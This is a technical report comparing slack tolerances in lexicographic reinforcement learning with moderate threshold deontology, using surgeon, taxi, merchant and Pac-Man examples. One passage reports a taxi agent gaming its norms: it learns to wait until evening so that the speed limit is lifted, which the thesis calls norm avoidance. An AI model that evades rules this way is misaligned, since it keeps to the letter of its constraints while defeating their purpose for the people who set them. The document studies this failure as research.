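# Slack tolerances in lexicographic reinforcement learning as a model of moderate deontology

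## What moderate deontologists hold and what a lexicographic learner does

Moderate deontologists hold that morality forbids certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, even when they would do more good than harm, but that such acts become permissible when enough is at stake. Lexicographic reinforcement learning is a machine learning technique that trains agents by trial and error to pursue several objectives in a strict order of priority. The second objective matters only between options that tie on the first. Designers often loosen this order with a tolerance, or slack, which lets the agent fall a set amount short of the best it could do on the first objective if this improves its performance on the second.

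A designer could rank respect for a moral constraint above the good the agent can do. With a slack tolerance, the agent would usually respect the constraint but occasionally break it to do something good. That looks a lot like moderate deontology. Whether the two are really alike depends on exactly what the philosophers claim and what the algorithm computes.

### One killing, five lives, a million lives

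A surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and a healthy patient whose organs would save them all. The surgeon can kill the healthy patient to save the five, with no other important consequences. *Deontological Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007, substantially revised December 2024) presents this case, Transplant, as a well-worn objection to consequentialism, the view that an act is right only if it brings about the best state of affairs. Five lives outweigh one, so a consequentialist seems bound to approve of the operation.

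Deontologists hold that people are subject to moral constraints, which prohibit certain kinds of act even when performing one would lead to a better outcome. A constraint governs each agent's own conduct rather than setting a goal for the world as a whole. On the most familiar versions of the view, a surgeon may not kill one patient even to stop two colleagues from each killing one of theirs. From here on, "infringement" means any act that goes against a constraint, whether or not it is justified.

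Suppose instead that the healthy patient carries the only known antibodies against an epidemic that will otherwise kill a million people, and that extracting enough of them to stop it will kill him. The consequentialist gives the same answer as before, but deontologists disagree with each other about this case.

Absolutists hold that no consequences can justify the killing, so the surgeon must let the million die. The encyclopedia entry calls this the Kantian response, after Kant's endorsement of the saying "do justice though the world perish". Opponents call it fanaticism. Moderate deontologists, also known as threshold deontologists, forbid the killing when it would save five people but permit it when it would save a million. They permit an infringement once the amount of good at stake reaches the stakes threshold, T. In the surgeon's case, T is more than five lives and at most a million,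 and critics have long complained that any exact figure in that range looks arbitrary.

In *Deontology*, Rawling distinguishes absolutists from moderates by how strong they take the reason not to kill an innocent person to be. Absolutists hold that its strength is infinite, while moderates hold that it is finite but greater than the value of the outcomes alone would warrant. This extra strength separates moderates from consequentialists, who also think that killing one person to save others becomes right at some point, but at much lower stakes.

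The verdict above T is less settled. Some of the moderates whom Rawling describes think the killing becomes permissible there, while others think it becomes a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats it as an open question whether someone past the threshold should maximise the good or still give her own infringements extra weight. There is no such doubt below T, and since defenders usually set T very high, the moderate's verdicts stay close to the absolutist's in most cases that people actually face.

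Moderates also differ over whether T depends on the wrong in question. In the simple version, T is a single level of awfulness past which all constraints lose their overriding force, so justifying a lie would take as great a catastrophe as justifying a killing. In what the encyclopedia calls "sliding scale" threshold deontology, T rises with the gravity of the wrong, so it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

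A little notation brings out what separates the two. Let w stand for the gravity of the wrong and G for the good at stake. The fixed version permits an infringement when G ≥ T. The sliding version permits it when G ≥ T(w), where T(w) grows as w grows. Suppose the growth is strictly proportional, so that T(w) = λw for some number λ. The condition then becomes

G − λw ≥ 0,

and this amounts to adding up goods and bads after multiplying the agent's own wrongs by λ. It is the simplest way to see a worry that the encyclopedia entry reports: the sliding scale may give exactly the verdicts of a consequentialism that puts extra weight on the agent's own acts. If T(w) curves, or jumps between one class of wrong and the next, no single weight will reproduce it, though someone determined enough could still write it as a sum with varying weights. So the theory faces its own version of the question that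 will come up for the learner, and faced it long before anyone thought of programming it.

### What the learner works with

Reinforcement learning starts from a formal description of the world in which the agent acts, usually a Markov decision process. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition. The world has a set S of possible states, and the agent has a set A of possible actions. A transition function P gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. (The paper calls this function T, but this report uses T for the stakes threshold.) A reward function R assigns a number to each such step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A probability distribution over starting states completes the definition. The process is called "Markov" because what happens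 next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy, π, is the agent's complete rule of conduct. For every state it gives the action the agent takes, or the probability with which it takes each one. The value of a policy, V(π), is the total reward the agent can expect to collect by following it from the start:

V(π) = E[ r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … ],

where r(t) is the reward at step t and E is the average over everything that chance might do. Learning means changing the policy in the light of experience until its value is as high as the agent can get it.

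A learner with two objectives has two reward functions and so two values. V1, the value on the primary objective, here measures how well the agent respects the constraint. V2, the value on the secondary objective, measures the good the agent can do. In the simplest scoring, each infringement earns −1 on the primary objective and everything else earns 0, so V1 is at most 0.

Lexicographic order is named after the dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only among words with the same first letter. Policy π ranks above policy π′ if V1(π) > V1(π′), or if V1(π) = V1(π′) and V2(π) > V2(π′). *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that follow social and legal norms, illustrates the order with a self-driving taxi. A customer is waiting on a city street with a parking spot nearby and a speed limit of 50 kph. Stopping in the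 road has an expected reward of 100 but breaks a parking rule. Driving to the parking spot at 70 kph has an expected reward of 80 but breaks the speed limit. Driving there at 50 kph would bring 60 and at 30 kph would bring 40, and neither breaks any rule. The strict order first rules out the two violations and then prefers 50 kph to 30. The taxi gives up 40 points by not stopping in the road, and it would make the same choice however large that loss was.

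The same goes for the surgeon. Killing the patient scores −1 on the primary objective and n on the secondary one, where n is the number of lives saved. Refraining scores 0 on both. Refraining wins whether n is five or a million, so a strictly lexicographic surgeon is an absolutist.

Formal work supports the match between absolutism and lexicographic ordering. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives an axiom for what it means for an agent to treat one outcome as infinitely bad. It proves that an agent satisfies the axiom if and only if it ranks gambles first by the probability of avoiding that outcome and only then by expected utility given that it avoids it. Rawling's infinitely strong reasons therefore have a fairly exact mathematical counterpart. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, also models absolutism as a lexicographic order, with duties first and expected value second.

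The strict order also has absolutism's problem with risk. Almost anything a person does carries some chance of killing someone, and Barrington gives the example of driving to the supermarket. If the drive raises the expected number of killings by one in a billion and staying at home does not, V1 is lower for the drive, and a strict learner stays at home however much the groceries are worth. In a world full of small risks, the secondary objective would hardly ever affect the learner's choice.

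### The tolerance rule

The usual remedy is to let near-ties count as ties. Let V1* be the highest V1 that any policy can attain. The tolerance rule is then:

maximise V2(π) among the policies π with V1(π) ≥ V1* − δ.

The overall tolerance is a number δ ≥ 0. The rule finds the best attainable V1, keeps every policy whose V1 is within δ of it, and picks from these the one with the highest V2. At δ = 0 this is the strict order again. Once δ exceeds the whole range of V1, the primary objective no longer rules out any policy. Skalse and colleagues define the same rule for any number of ranked objectives and call it lexicographic ε-optimality.

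The rule measures the shortfall from the best the agent can do, which may still involve infringements. If even the best available course of action involves one infringement, V1* is −1, and a tolerance of 0.3 sets the cut-off at −1.3. Designers can implement the idea in other ways, and *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes two of them: a slack applied separately to the choice of action in each state, and a fixed level that an action must reach.

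Alcaraz proposes a tolerance to answer the criticism that a strict order is too rigid about norms, and illustrates it with three actions available to an agent in a single state. The thesis gives each action two Q-values. A Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards. If this is the only choice the agent ever makes, each action is a whole policy and its Q-values are V1 and V2.

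| Action | V1 (violations) | V2 (reward) | The agent picks it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 | δ is below 0.2 |
| b | −1 | 20 | δ is 1 or more |
| c | −0.2 | 15 | δ is at least 0.2 and below 1 |

Each violation costs one point, so b means one violation in expectation, and c can stand for a one-in-five chance of one. Under the strict order, a is the only action that reaches the top score of 0 on violations, and the agent picks it for a reward of 10. With δ = 0.3 the cut-off is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Action b falls below it. Actions a and c survive, and c wins on reward, 15 to 10. The last column of the table extends the calculation to other tolerances. (The sentence that introduces the example in the thesis attributes the very small risk to b, but the figures show that it belongs to c. One in five is also not very small.)

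These numbers apply only if the agent settles on one action. A policy that mixed b and c at random could use up the slack that c leaves over, and the form of the tolerance determines whether this is allowed. The reward column in the thesis measures success at a task, such as picking up a passenger. To compare this with moderate deontology, we have to treat reward as the good at stake, because a moderate would breach a constraint to avert a disaster but not to increase a taxi company's profits.

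The tolerance also has practical uses in training. The values that an agent learns are estimates, and Alcaraz points out that a strict order would discard an action with an estimated value of 0.998 in favour of one at 0.999, even when training has not finished and the difference is meaningless. In one family of their algorithms, Skalse and colleagues include a small tolerance to give the optimisation some leeway, and they shrink it as training goes on. A reader therefore cannot tell from the value of δ alone whether it reflects noise in the estimates, a view about acceptable risk, or a moral judgement about when a constraint should yield.

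### Comparisons already in print

The closest published formal method to the tolerance is Barrington's answer to the supermarket problem. His agent calculates each act's expected "deontic weight", the degree to which it upholds or breaches duties, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number n. It then breaks ties by expected value. With n = 0.5, the three-action table gives the same result as with a tolerance of 0.3, because −0.2 rounds to 0, so c ties with a and wins on reward. Rounding uses a fixed grid, so two acts with almost the same risk can round to different values, while the tolerance measures every option against the best one. The larger difference is in purpose. Barrington wants an absolutist agent that can still do everyday things, and argues for such agents on the grounds that they would refuse some acts whatever the stakes.

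*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) comes closer to moderate deontology in its moral theory. It models W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which it classifies as "nonabsolutist" and on which each duty binds unless something weightier overrides it. The paper's self-driving car may neglect its duties only as long as the expected total penalty stays within a tolerance. On one navigation task, raising that tolerance from 3 to 9 made the drive quicker and halved the "price of morality", the loss in performance relative to a car with no ethical restrictions, from about 16% to about 8%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sees some similarity between Ross's approach and threshold deontology, but places the latter nearer to absolutism because of its high thresholds. The car's tolerance is some way from such a threshold, because it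 allows less careful driving in exchange for a shorter travel time.

The charge of fanaticism also appears in the engineering literature. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) acknowledges that strictly ranked duties expose an agent to this charge, and suggests a threshold at which the agent has met an obligation "well enough". It describes this threshold as an ethical hyper-parameter, meaning a morally loaded setting that someone has to choose. But the slack applies to a duty to rescue, whereas a moderate deontologist relaxes the constraints themselves. The agent may take a less direct route to a drowning person, provided it violates no constraint on the way.

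One paper, *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), addresses threshold deontology by name, but it uses no slack tolerance. Its imagined agent, FROBO, represents the force of deontological obligations with much larger numbers than those in its utilitarian evaluations. Because these numbers are finite, a large enough utilitarian value can outweigh an obligation, a trade-off the paper states openly.

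Recent builders of such systems tend to be wary of philosophical labels. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) train agents in a survival game where the game score counts only while an episode stays within a stated budget of violations. They stress that they chose the moral parameters by hand. They also compare this rule with simpler penalty schemes, including one called "absolute", which they describe as "mechanical rather than philosophical". In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) considers moderate deontology as a moral code for advanced AI and assumes that there is some way to instill it. He concludes that systems that follow standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe, so even a learner that modeled the moderate's view perfectly could be dangerous.

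No published work appears to compare the tolerance δ directly with the moderate's threshold T. That comparison is new to this report, as is the reading of Alcaraz's reward column as moral good.

T and δ are in different units. T is an amount of good, the least that must be at stake before an infringement becomes permissible. δ is an amount of expected infringement, the most that the agent may add to the unavoidable minimum. They can be treated as counterparts because each marks a point at which the constraint stops settling what to do. But the agent in the table accepted a one-in-five risk of a violation for five extra points, and an agent that added up the two columns, at a suitable exchange rate λ between violations and reward, would also have picked c. This leaves open whether δ is a counterpart of the moderate's threshold or just a trade-off between violations and reward.

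## Writing the moral constraint as a primary objective

A tolerance relaxes whatever the primary objective measures, so the designer has to choose that measure first. Even simply scoring −1 for each infringement commits the designer to answers to several questions that moral philosophers dispute.

### What to count

To model deontology, V1 has to count only the agent's own infringements. The surgeon from the earlier example can kill one patient to stop two colleagues from each killing one of theirs. If V1 counts everyone's killings, killing scores −1 and refraining scores −2, so a strictly lexicographic surgeon kills. Philosophers call this kind of view a "utilitarianism of rights", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as consequentialism because it turns respect for rights into one more good to maximise. If V1 counts only the surgeon's own killings, refraining scores 0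 and she refrains, as most deontologists think she should.

A designer can easily build the wrong measure by accident. For example, a signal that gives −1 whenever a patient dies does not show who killed him, or whether anyone did. Deontologists disagree about what makes an infringement the agent's own. Some look at what she intended, and some at what her action caused. Others require both, so for them a merely negligent killing does not breach the constraint. Many also treat letting someone die differently from killing. According to the encyclopedia entry, if every death the agent could have prevented counted, she could not justify failing to throw a rope to one person in order to save two others.

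Infringements also differ in gravity, and counting them equally makes a lie as bad as a killing. If the designer instead gives a lie a weight of 1 and a killing a weight of 1,000, a strict learner will kill one person to avoid telling 1,001 lies. Alcaraz mentions this kind of accumulation as a feature of weights, since many minor violations can add up to something worse than one serious violation. That seems reasonable for traffic rules, but few deontologists would accept it for killing. A designer can prevent it by giving each norm its own objective and ranking the objectives, so that no number of lies outweighs a killing. But this brings back the supermarket problem, because the learner would tell any number of lies to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone.

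When outcomes are uncertain, there is a further choice between minimising the expected number of infringements and minimising the probability of committing at least one. Suppose a cautious policy always leads to exactly one infringement, while a gamble has a 10% chance of leading to 20 and otherwise leads to none. The cautious policy has the lower expected number of infringements (1 rather than 2), but the gamble has the lower probability of at least one (10% rather than 100%).

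Absolutists have some reason to prefer the probability of any infringement, since the proof in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* concerns the probability of avoiding an infinitely bad outcome. But after one infringement that probability is 100% whatever the agent does next, so the primary objective gives the agent no reason to avoid further infringements.

If the designer discounts later infringements, as reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, a learner scored on the expected number of infringements can improve its score just by delaying them. With a discount factor of 0.99, an infringement 69 steps away counts for slightly less than half of one now, so two at that distance count for less than one now. Alcaraz recommends a discount factor of 1 for violations in tasks that end, so that distant but inevitable violations keep their full weight, although the thesis lists a factor of 0.99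 for its experiments.

### One killing today or two tomorrow

A deeper difficulty remains even if the designer counts only the agent's own infringements, equally and without discounting. Suppose someone has given the surgeon a drug that will make her kill two patients tomorrow. The only antidote must be extracted from a healthy patient's organs, which would kill him. V1 is −1 if she kills him today and −2 if she refrains, so a strictly lexicographic surgeon kills him to minimize her own killings.

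Adding a tolerance does not make the surgeon respect the constraint. The best attainable V1 is −1, so with any tolerance below 1 she still has to kill. With a tolerance of 1 or more she is permitted to refrain, but will do so only if refraining scores better on the secondary objective. Here it scores worse, because two people die instead of one.

The case depends on tomorrow's killings being unavoidable. A strict learner calculates V1 on the assumption that it will act as well as possible from tomorrow onwards, so if the surgeon could choose not to kill anyone then, refraining today would score 0. The philosophical puzzle also covers people who expect to do wrong freely in the future.

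Deontologists, including moderates, would usually forbid the killing, but it is hard to explain why. When the later killers are the surgeon's colleagues, a deontologist can reply that the surgeon is responsible for her own conduct, not theirs. That reply fails here because all the killings would be hers. The encyclopedia entry describes agent-centred deontology as telling each of us to keep our own moral house in order, which seems to favour one killing over two. Yet the same entry describes deontologists who forbid an intentional killing even when it would reduce the agent's own later killings. They need a reason that applies to the present act, not just to the person.

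The entry discusses two ways of supplying one. The first is to deny that wrongs add up. On this view, two murders are no worse than one, because no single person suffers the combined wrong of both. This creates a serious problem, because if wrongs to different people do not add up, neither do harms, and it becomes hard to explain why anyone should divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. The learner also cannot be modelled this way, because its V1 is a sum.

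Alternatively, a deontologist can accept that two murders are worse than one but hold that the norm excludes this fact from the decision. Under Joseph Raz's idea of a "protected reason", for example, a norm gives the agent a reason to comply and also removes the usual force of some opposing considerations. The entry says this idea needs a good deal of defence, and asks why a fairly mild constraint should not give way when breaking it once would prevent many later violations.

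A moderate can accept that last point, since she might well allow the surgeon to kill one patient if this were the only way the surgeon could avoid killing a million. The learner would also kill one to avoid killing a million, but it would do the same to avoid killing two or, with fractional risks, an expected 1.01.

People who build these systems tend to see this behaviour as an advantage. Schiehl (2023) writes in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a designer might want an agent to violate norms intentionally if this avoids further violations later. Alcaraz criticises systems that cannot break a norm now to avoid a worse violation later. They are probably right about parking rules, but the behaviour becomes a problem when the same objective represents a constraint against killing.

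### Possible repairs

The most direct repair is to penalise only the current act. Killing today then scores −1 and refraining scores 0, so the surgeon refrains. But an agent that considers only its current act will get into situations where it cannot avoid doing wrong. Suppose a delivery robot may not break promises and can be in only one place at noon. It breaks no promise when it promises one customer a noon delivery, or when it promises the same to a second customer across town. It scores 0 both times, but at noon it has to break one of the promises.

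Another repair is to remove forbidden actions from the agent's options. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes an earlier supervisor that passes on only the actions that comply with the norms or, if there are none, recommends those that violate the norms least. Alcaraz objects that an agent under such a supervisor may choose a legal action that makes a later violation unavoidable, and that it has not learned to predict the further violations that an illegal action would bring. A more basic problem for a model of moderate deontology is that if the surgeon can never select the killing while refraining is an option, she cannot select it to save a million people either. The filter makes her an absolutist, and no tolerance can change that unless the designer also gives the filter a rule for switching off when enough is at stake.

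| Primary objective | Score for killing today | Score for refraining | What the strict surgeon does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of her own killings | −1 | −2 | Kills |
| Probability that she kills at least once | 100% | 100% | Kills, because saving more lives breaks the tie |
| Killings by the current act only | −1 | 0 | Refrains |
| Any, with forbidden actions removed | Not available | Only option | Refrains |

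A combination might do better. Schiehl describes a procedure of Neufeld's that first keeps the actions with the lowest long-run penalty, then keeps those that break the fewest norms now, and finally picks the one with the highest reward. Reversing the first two steps would make the surgeon refrain, because her current act would be judged first. It would also stop the robot from making its second promise, because neither promising nor declining breaks a norm now, so the long-run penalty would decide. But under the reversed order, no number of later killings could justify one now, so a moderate would still need some way to relax it. Neither Schiehl nor Alcaraz uses this order.

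### From rules to a score

The examples so far assume that someone can tell the learner when it has broken a constraint. In practice, a rulebook contains definitions and exceptions, and some system has to apply them thousands of times during training. Neufeld gives the example of a rule against proceeding at a red light, with permission to turn right if it is safe. To apply this rule, a system needs *regulative* norms, which state what the agent must, may or must not do. It also needs *constitutive* norms, which state what counts as what. For example, turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within a metre of another object might count as unsafe.

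Alcaraz's system scores the state that the agent has reached. Take a taxi that has stopped on a city road beside an almost empty car park. The system works out its score in four steps:

1. It translates the raw state into simple facts: the vehicle is a taxi, it is on the road, it has stopped, and there are free parking spaces within 40 metres.
2. For each norm, it consults models of the interested parties, here the taxi company and law enforcement. Each model uses constitutive norms to turn the facts into arguments about whether the norm applies. For the ban on stopping in the road, the company's model supplies an exception for taxis. The law enforcement model supplies the argument that there is parking nearby.
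3. It merges the arguments into a graph that records which argument attacks which, and finds the ones that survive. An argument survives if nothing attacks it, or if other surviving arguments defeat all its attackers. The nearby parking defeats the exception for taxis, so the ban survives.
4. If a norm survives and the agent has not complied with it, the system gives −1 for that norm, and otherwise 0. It then adds up the scores. The taxi has broken the ban on stopping but is not speeding, so its total is −1.

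The learner builds its Q-values for violations from these totals.

This signal depends only on outcomes. A reckless drive that hurts nobody scores 0, though the learner's average over many such drives still reflects the risk. Because intentions do not affect the signal, it suits deontologists who care about what agents cause better than those who care about what agents intend. When the arguments are evenly balanced, the system uses a ranking of the parties. If the ranking does not settle the matter, the system drops the norm and the agent receives no penalty.

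An agent can also avoid recording violations by creating the conditions that exempt it from a rule. In one of Alcaraz's tests, the taxi learned to wait until evening, when having a passenger on board counted as running late, which lifted the speed limit. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Critics of deontology similarly object that people can reshape a forbidden act until it falls just outside the rule. The legal scholar Leo Katz calls this "avoision". A primary objective that counts violations cannot detect norm avoidance, because the agent breaks no rule.

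Schiehl's system scores the choice of an action in a state. It passes the facts about the state, the chosen action and the norms to a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules. The prover works out what is obligatory, and the system returns the number of unfulfilled obligations with a minus sign. Neufeld's original version gave a fixed penalty whenever the prover could show that the action was forbidden, however many norms it broke. Neufeld proved that the size of this penalty makes no difference under a strict order, but it does matter once there is a tolerance to compare it with.

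Neither system deals naturally with duties that stretch over time, such as reaching the market before sunset. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) handle these duties with "ordered normative restraining bolts", named after the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*. For each norm, the designer writes a temporal logic formula describing what violates it. For the market duty, the formula is roughly "the merchant was at home, and the sun went down before it reached the market". Software converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events occur and reaches a final state when the violation is complete. The learner observes the automaton's current state as well as its own surroundings, so it can track that it has left home and still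 has to reach the market.

Each time the automaton is about to enter its final state, the learner receives −1 on that norm's own objective. The automaton then resets so that repeated violations also count. Neufeld and colleagues penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance because an agent rewarded for compliance could prolong its task to collect more reward. They prove that a policy optimal for every norm at once minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm. The theorem is therefore also a precise statement of the surgeon's problem, because a policy that minimises this number will break a norm now if doing so prevents enough violations later.

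### When norms conflict

In Alcaraz's system, the argument graph settles disagreements about whether a norm applies. When two norms both apply but conflict, the learner instead minimises total violations, so in the basic version it breaks one norm to avoid breaking two, whatever the norms are. Alcaraz suggests weights or a ranking for designers who want some norms to matter more.

Schiehl's system can resolve a conflict between norms before it reaches the learner. The designer states which norm takes priority, and the prover no longer derives the lower-priority obligation, so breaking it carries no penalty. This resembles what the encyclopedia entry calls specificationism, the view that a full statement of each moral norm would already contain its exceptions and priorities, so that real duties never conflict. If every available action still violates some norm, the learner searches for the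 policy with the fewest violations in the long run.

Neufeld and colleagues instead keep both norms in force and rank them. In their test, a merchant's most important norm is to reach the market before sunset, and its second is to stay out of dangerous areas. Every route to the market crosses one such area. With only the norm about danger, the merchant circles near its home until time runs out. With both norms ranked, it crosses the unavoidable dangerous area but goes around a second one, even though the route through that second area offers more resources to sell.

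The merchant is trained on a single weighted sum, with penalties calculated to produce the same behaviour as the ranking. The penalties are 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the less important norm carries the larger one. They reflect what the merchant stands to gain or lose in this particular world and do not measure how morally serious each violation is.

### Duties that arise after a violation

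Some duties, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only because the agent has already failed to meet another duty. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full. If the cabinet is not full, the agent ought to place an order. Schiehl uses an example from philosophy, in which you should not murder, but if you do, you should murder gently.

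On the "sub-ideal" reading, which Schiehl recommends for autonomous agents, a gentle murder is still wrong and a brutal one is worse. It would be a bad mistake to adopt the reading Schiehl calls "compensatory", on which a gentle murder is fine because obeying the rule to murder gently makes up entirely for breaking the rule against murder. Neufeld's fixed penalty cannot express that a brutal murder is worse, because both murders get the same score. Nor can the probability of committing at least one violation, which is 100% in both cases. According to Neufeld and colleagues, methods that maximise the probability of satisfying a logical formula cannot handle norms.

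Schiehl's count does separate the cases, giving 0 for no murder, −1 for a gentle one and −2 for a brutal one. To test it, Schiehl put Pac-Man in a corridor between two ghosts. One norm forbade eating ghosts, and another required Pac-Man to eat the orange ghost and not the blue one if it ate any. When Pac-Man was free to stand still, it did so in every test game and lost without eating anything. When it had to move, it ate the orange ghost every time.

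The merchant also has a duty of this kind. If bandits attack it in a dangerous area, it must hand over its goods. Neufeld and colleagues write this as a separate norm with its own violation formula, so a merchant that enters the area and fights breaks two norms, while one that enters and hands over its goods breaks one. Alcaraz's norms can also carry conditions, so a designer could add a norm that applies only after a violation. But the system evaluates one state at a time, so the current state would have to contain some trace of the earlier violation.

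In all these cases the score depends on how someone has written the rules. A brutal murder counts as twice as bad as a gentle one only because it breaks two rules instead of one. With a tolerance of 1, the learner could commit the gentle murder, but not the brutal one, to serve the secondary objective. Schiehl acknowledges that counting every norm equally is a limitation and proposes weighting norms by their significance. But if the weighted violations still add up to a single total, enough lies can again outweigh a killing.

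## Choosing the form of the tolerance

After choosing a score for infringements, the designer has to turn the tolerance rule into something an agent can compute. The rule lets the agent fall up to δ short of the best attainable V1 to increase V2. Few published algorithms implement exactly this rule. Some instead use a level of V1 that the designer sets beforehand, some apply a tolerance separately to each choice, and some apply one to each update of a neural network during training. The form of the tolerance determines whether the agent can make one large exception to the constraint, many small ones, or both.

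The papers use the same letters for different quantities. Below, δ is always an overall tolerance, η a per-step tolerance and f a fixed floor.

### A fixed floor

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published an early form in 1998. The designer picks a floor f, and improvements in the primary objective above f count for nothing. As *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* describes the method, the learner clips every primary Q-value at the floor, replacing Q1(s, a) with

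min(f, Q1(s, a)).

It then keeps the actions with the highest clipped value and picks from them the one with the highest Q2. All actions that reach the floor tie, so the choice among them depends on the secondary objective.

Alcaraz's three actions have V1 and V2 values of 0 and 10 for a, −1 and 20 for b, and −0.2 and 15 for c. With a floor of f = −0.3, the V1 values of a and c are both clipped to −0.3 while b stays at −1, so the agent picks c for its higher V2. A tolerance of 0.3 also selects c, because the best attainable V1 is 0. Whenever perfect conduct is possible, a floor of −δ and a tolerance of δ permit the same actions.

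A tolerance measured from the best available score and a fixed floor give different results when some wrongdoing is unavoidable. If the delivery robot has promised to be in two places at noon, each of the three actions involves one extra infringement, so a scores −1, c −1.2 and b −2. With a tolerance of 0.3, the cut-off falls to −1.3 and the robot picks c as before. With a fixed floor of −0.3, no action is acceptable.

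If the floor is a hard constraint and no policy meets it, the algorithm has no policy to return. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein count this as a disadvantage of fixed constraints in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*. (An SSP, or stochastic shortest path problem, is a Markov decision process in which the agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost.) A tolerance measured from the best attainable value, V1*, always leaves at least one policy, because some policy attains V1* and is therefore within δ of it for any δ ≥ 0.

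Clipping also avoids the dead end, but by ranking the actions strictly when they all fall below the floor. In that case min(f, Q1) equals Q1, so the robot picks a, however much good c would do. A clipped agent is therefore lenient when some action meets the floor and absolutist when none does. A moderate deontologist seems to have little reason to want that combination.

A floor has the advantage of capping total infringements, which a tolerance does not do. If even the best policy commits 50 infringements, an agent with δ = 0.3 may plan for 50.3. Someone who wants such a cap would prefer a floor, but needs to know roughly what is attainable before setting it. Skalse and colleagues recommend lexicographic methods partly for designers who want an agent to be as safe as possible but do not know how safe it can be. Alcaraz also objects that the choice of a floor may be somewhat arbitrary, though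 the same is true of the tolerance in the thesis, which an expert has to set.

A further problem appears when the agent makes several decisions in a row. Vamplew and colleagues found that floor-based Q-learning fails when the primary objective gives rewards along the way instead of only at the end, because the method doesn't count rewards the agent has already received. A score of −1 for each infringement is a reward of this kind. Suppose the floor is −1 and the agent uses ordinary, unclipped Q-values, which are calculated as if it will behave as well as possible afterwards. At its first decision, infringing now and behaving perfectly later scores −1, so the infringement is acceptable. At the second decision, the first infringement is no longer counted, so a second one also scores −1 and is acceptable. After ten decisions, the agent may have committed ten infringements under a floor that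 seemed to allow one.

Clipping removes this error but makes the agent refuse every infringement until its last decision. With f = −1, the learner records a value of −1 even for a state from which it could commit no further infringements. When it uses that value to evaluate the previous state, an infringement there appears to bring the total to −2, so the agent refuses it. At the last decision nothing follows, so an infringement brings the total only to −1, which the rule permits.

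### A tolerance on every choice

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced a tolerance measured from the best available action. They thought a strict order too rigid because it rules out accepting a minimal risk for a large saving. Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities. It works as follows:

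1. It calculates Q1 for every action in every state. To do so, it keeps recomputing each state's value from the values of the states that can follow, until the numbers settle.
2. In each state s, it discards the actions that fall more than η short of the best one. This leaves the set A2(s) = { a : max Q1(s, a′) − Q1(s, a) ≤ η }, where the maximum runs over all actions a′.
3. It calculates Q2 in the same way, but allows only the surviving actions, both now and in later states.
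4. In each state, the agent takes the surviving action with the highest Q2.

Wray and colleagues prove that the final policy's V1 is at most η/(1 − γ) below the best achievable value, so a designer who wants to limit the total loss to δ can set η = (1 − γ)δ. They also prove that the calculation converges to a single solution for each objective.

The method also allows the order of priority to vary from state to state. In the driving example, a navigation system puts travel time first while the driver is alert and fatigue first once the driver is tired. Convergence then requires the extra assumption that the group of states with the largest error settles first and stays fixed. A designer modelling moderate deontology could put V2 first in every state where more than T is at stake. This would reproduce the moderate's threshold, but only because the designer had written it in by hand, without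 any contribution from the tolerance.

Skalse and colleagues adapt the filter to an agent that does not know the transition probabilities and has to learn from experience. The agent keeps running estimates of Q1 and Q2. Most of the time it filters the actions by Q1, then by Q2, and picks at random from what remains. Occasionally it tries a random action to keep learning about all of them. After each step it moves its estimate of Q2 towards the reward it just received plus the discounted best Q2 in the next state among the actions that pass the Q1 filter there.

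Their guarantee covers worlds with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, and requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. In the limit, V1 is at most η/(1 − γ) below the best attainable, and V2 is at most the same amount below that of a strictly lexicographic policy. They prove full convergence to such a policy only for tolerances smaller than any gap between two Q-values, which are too small for a designer who wants the tolerance to make a moral difference. With a larger tolerance, they cannot rule out that the policy keeps oscillating.

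The guarantee also doesn't extend past the second objective. Loosening the filter on the first objective may admit an action that does well on the second and arbitrarily badly on the third. This matters to a designer who ranks norms separately so that no number of lies counts as much as a killing. If killing ranks first, lying second and promise-breaking third, the theorem does not limit promise-breaking.

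Alcaraz's δ-lexicographic selection, which produced the three-action example, is also a per-step tolerance despite its name. It applies the filter to the Q-values in the agent's current state and drops the tolerance for the last objective. Alcaraz also suggests a percentage version, with a cut-off at

max Q1 − (ρ/100) × | max Q1 − min Q1 |.

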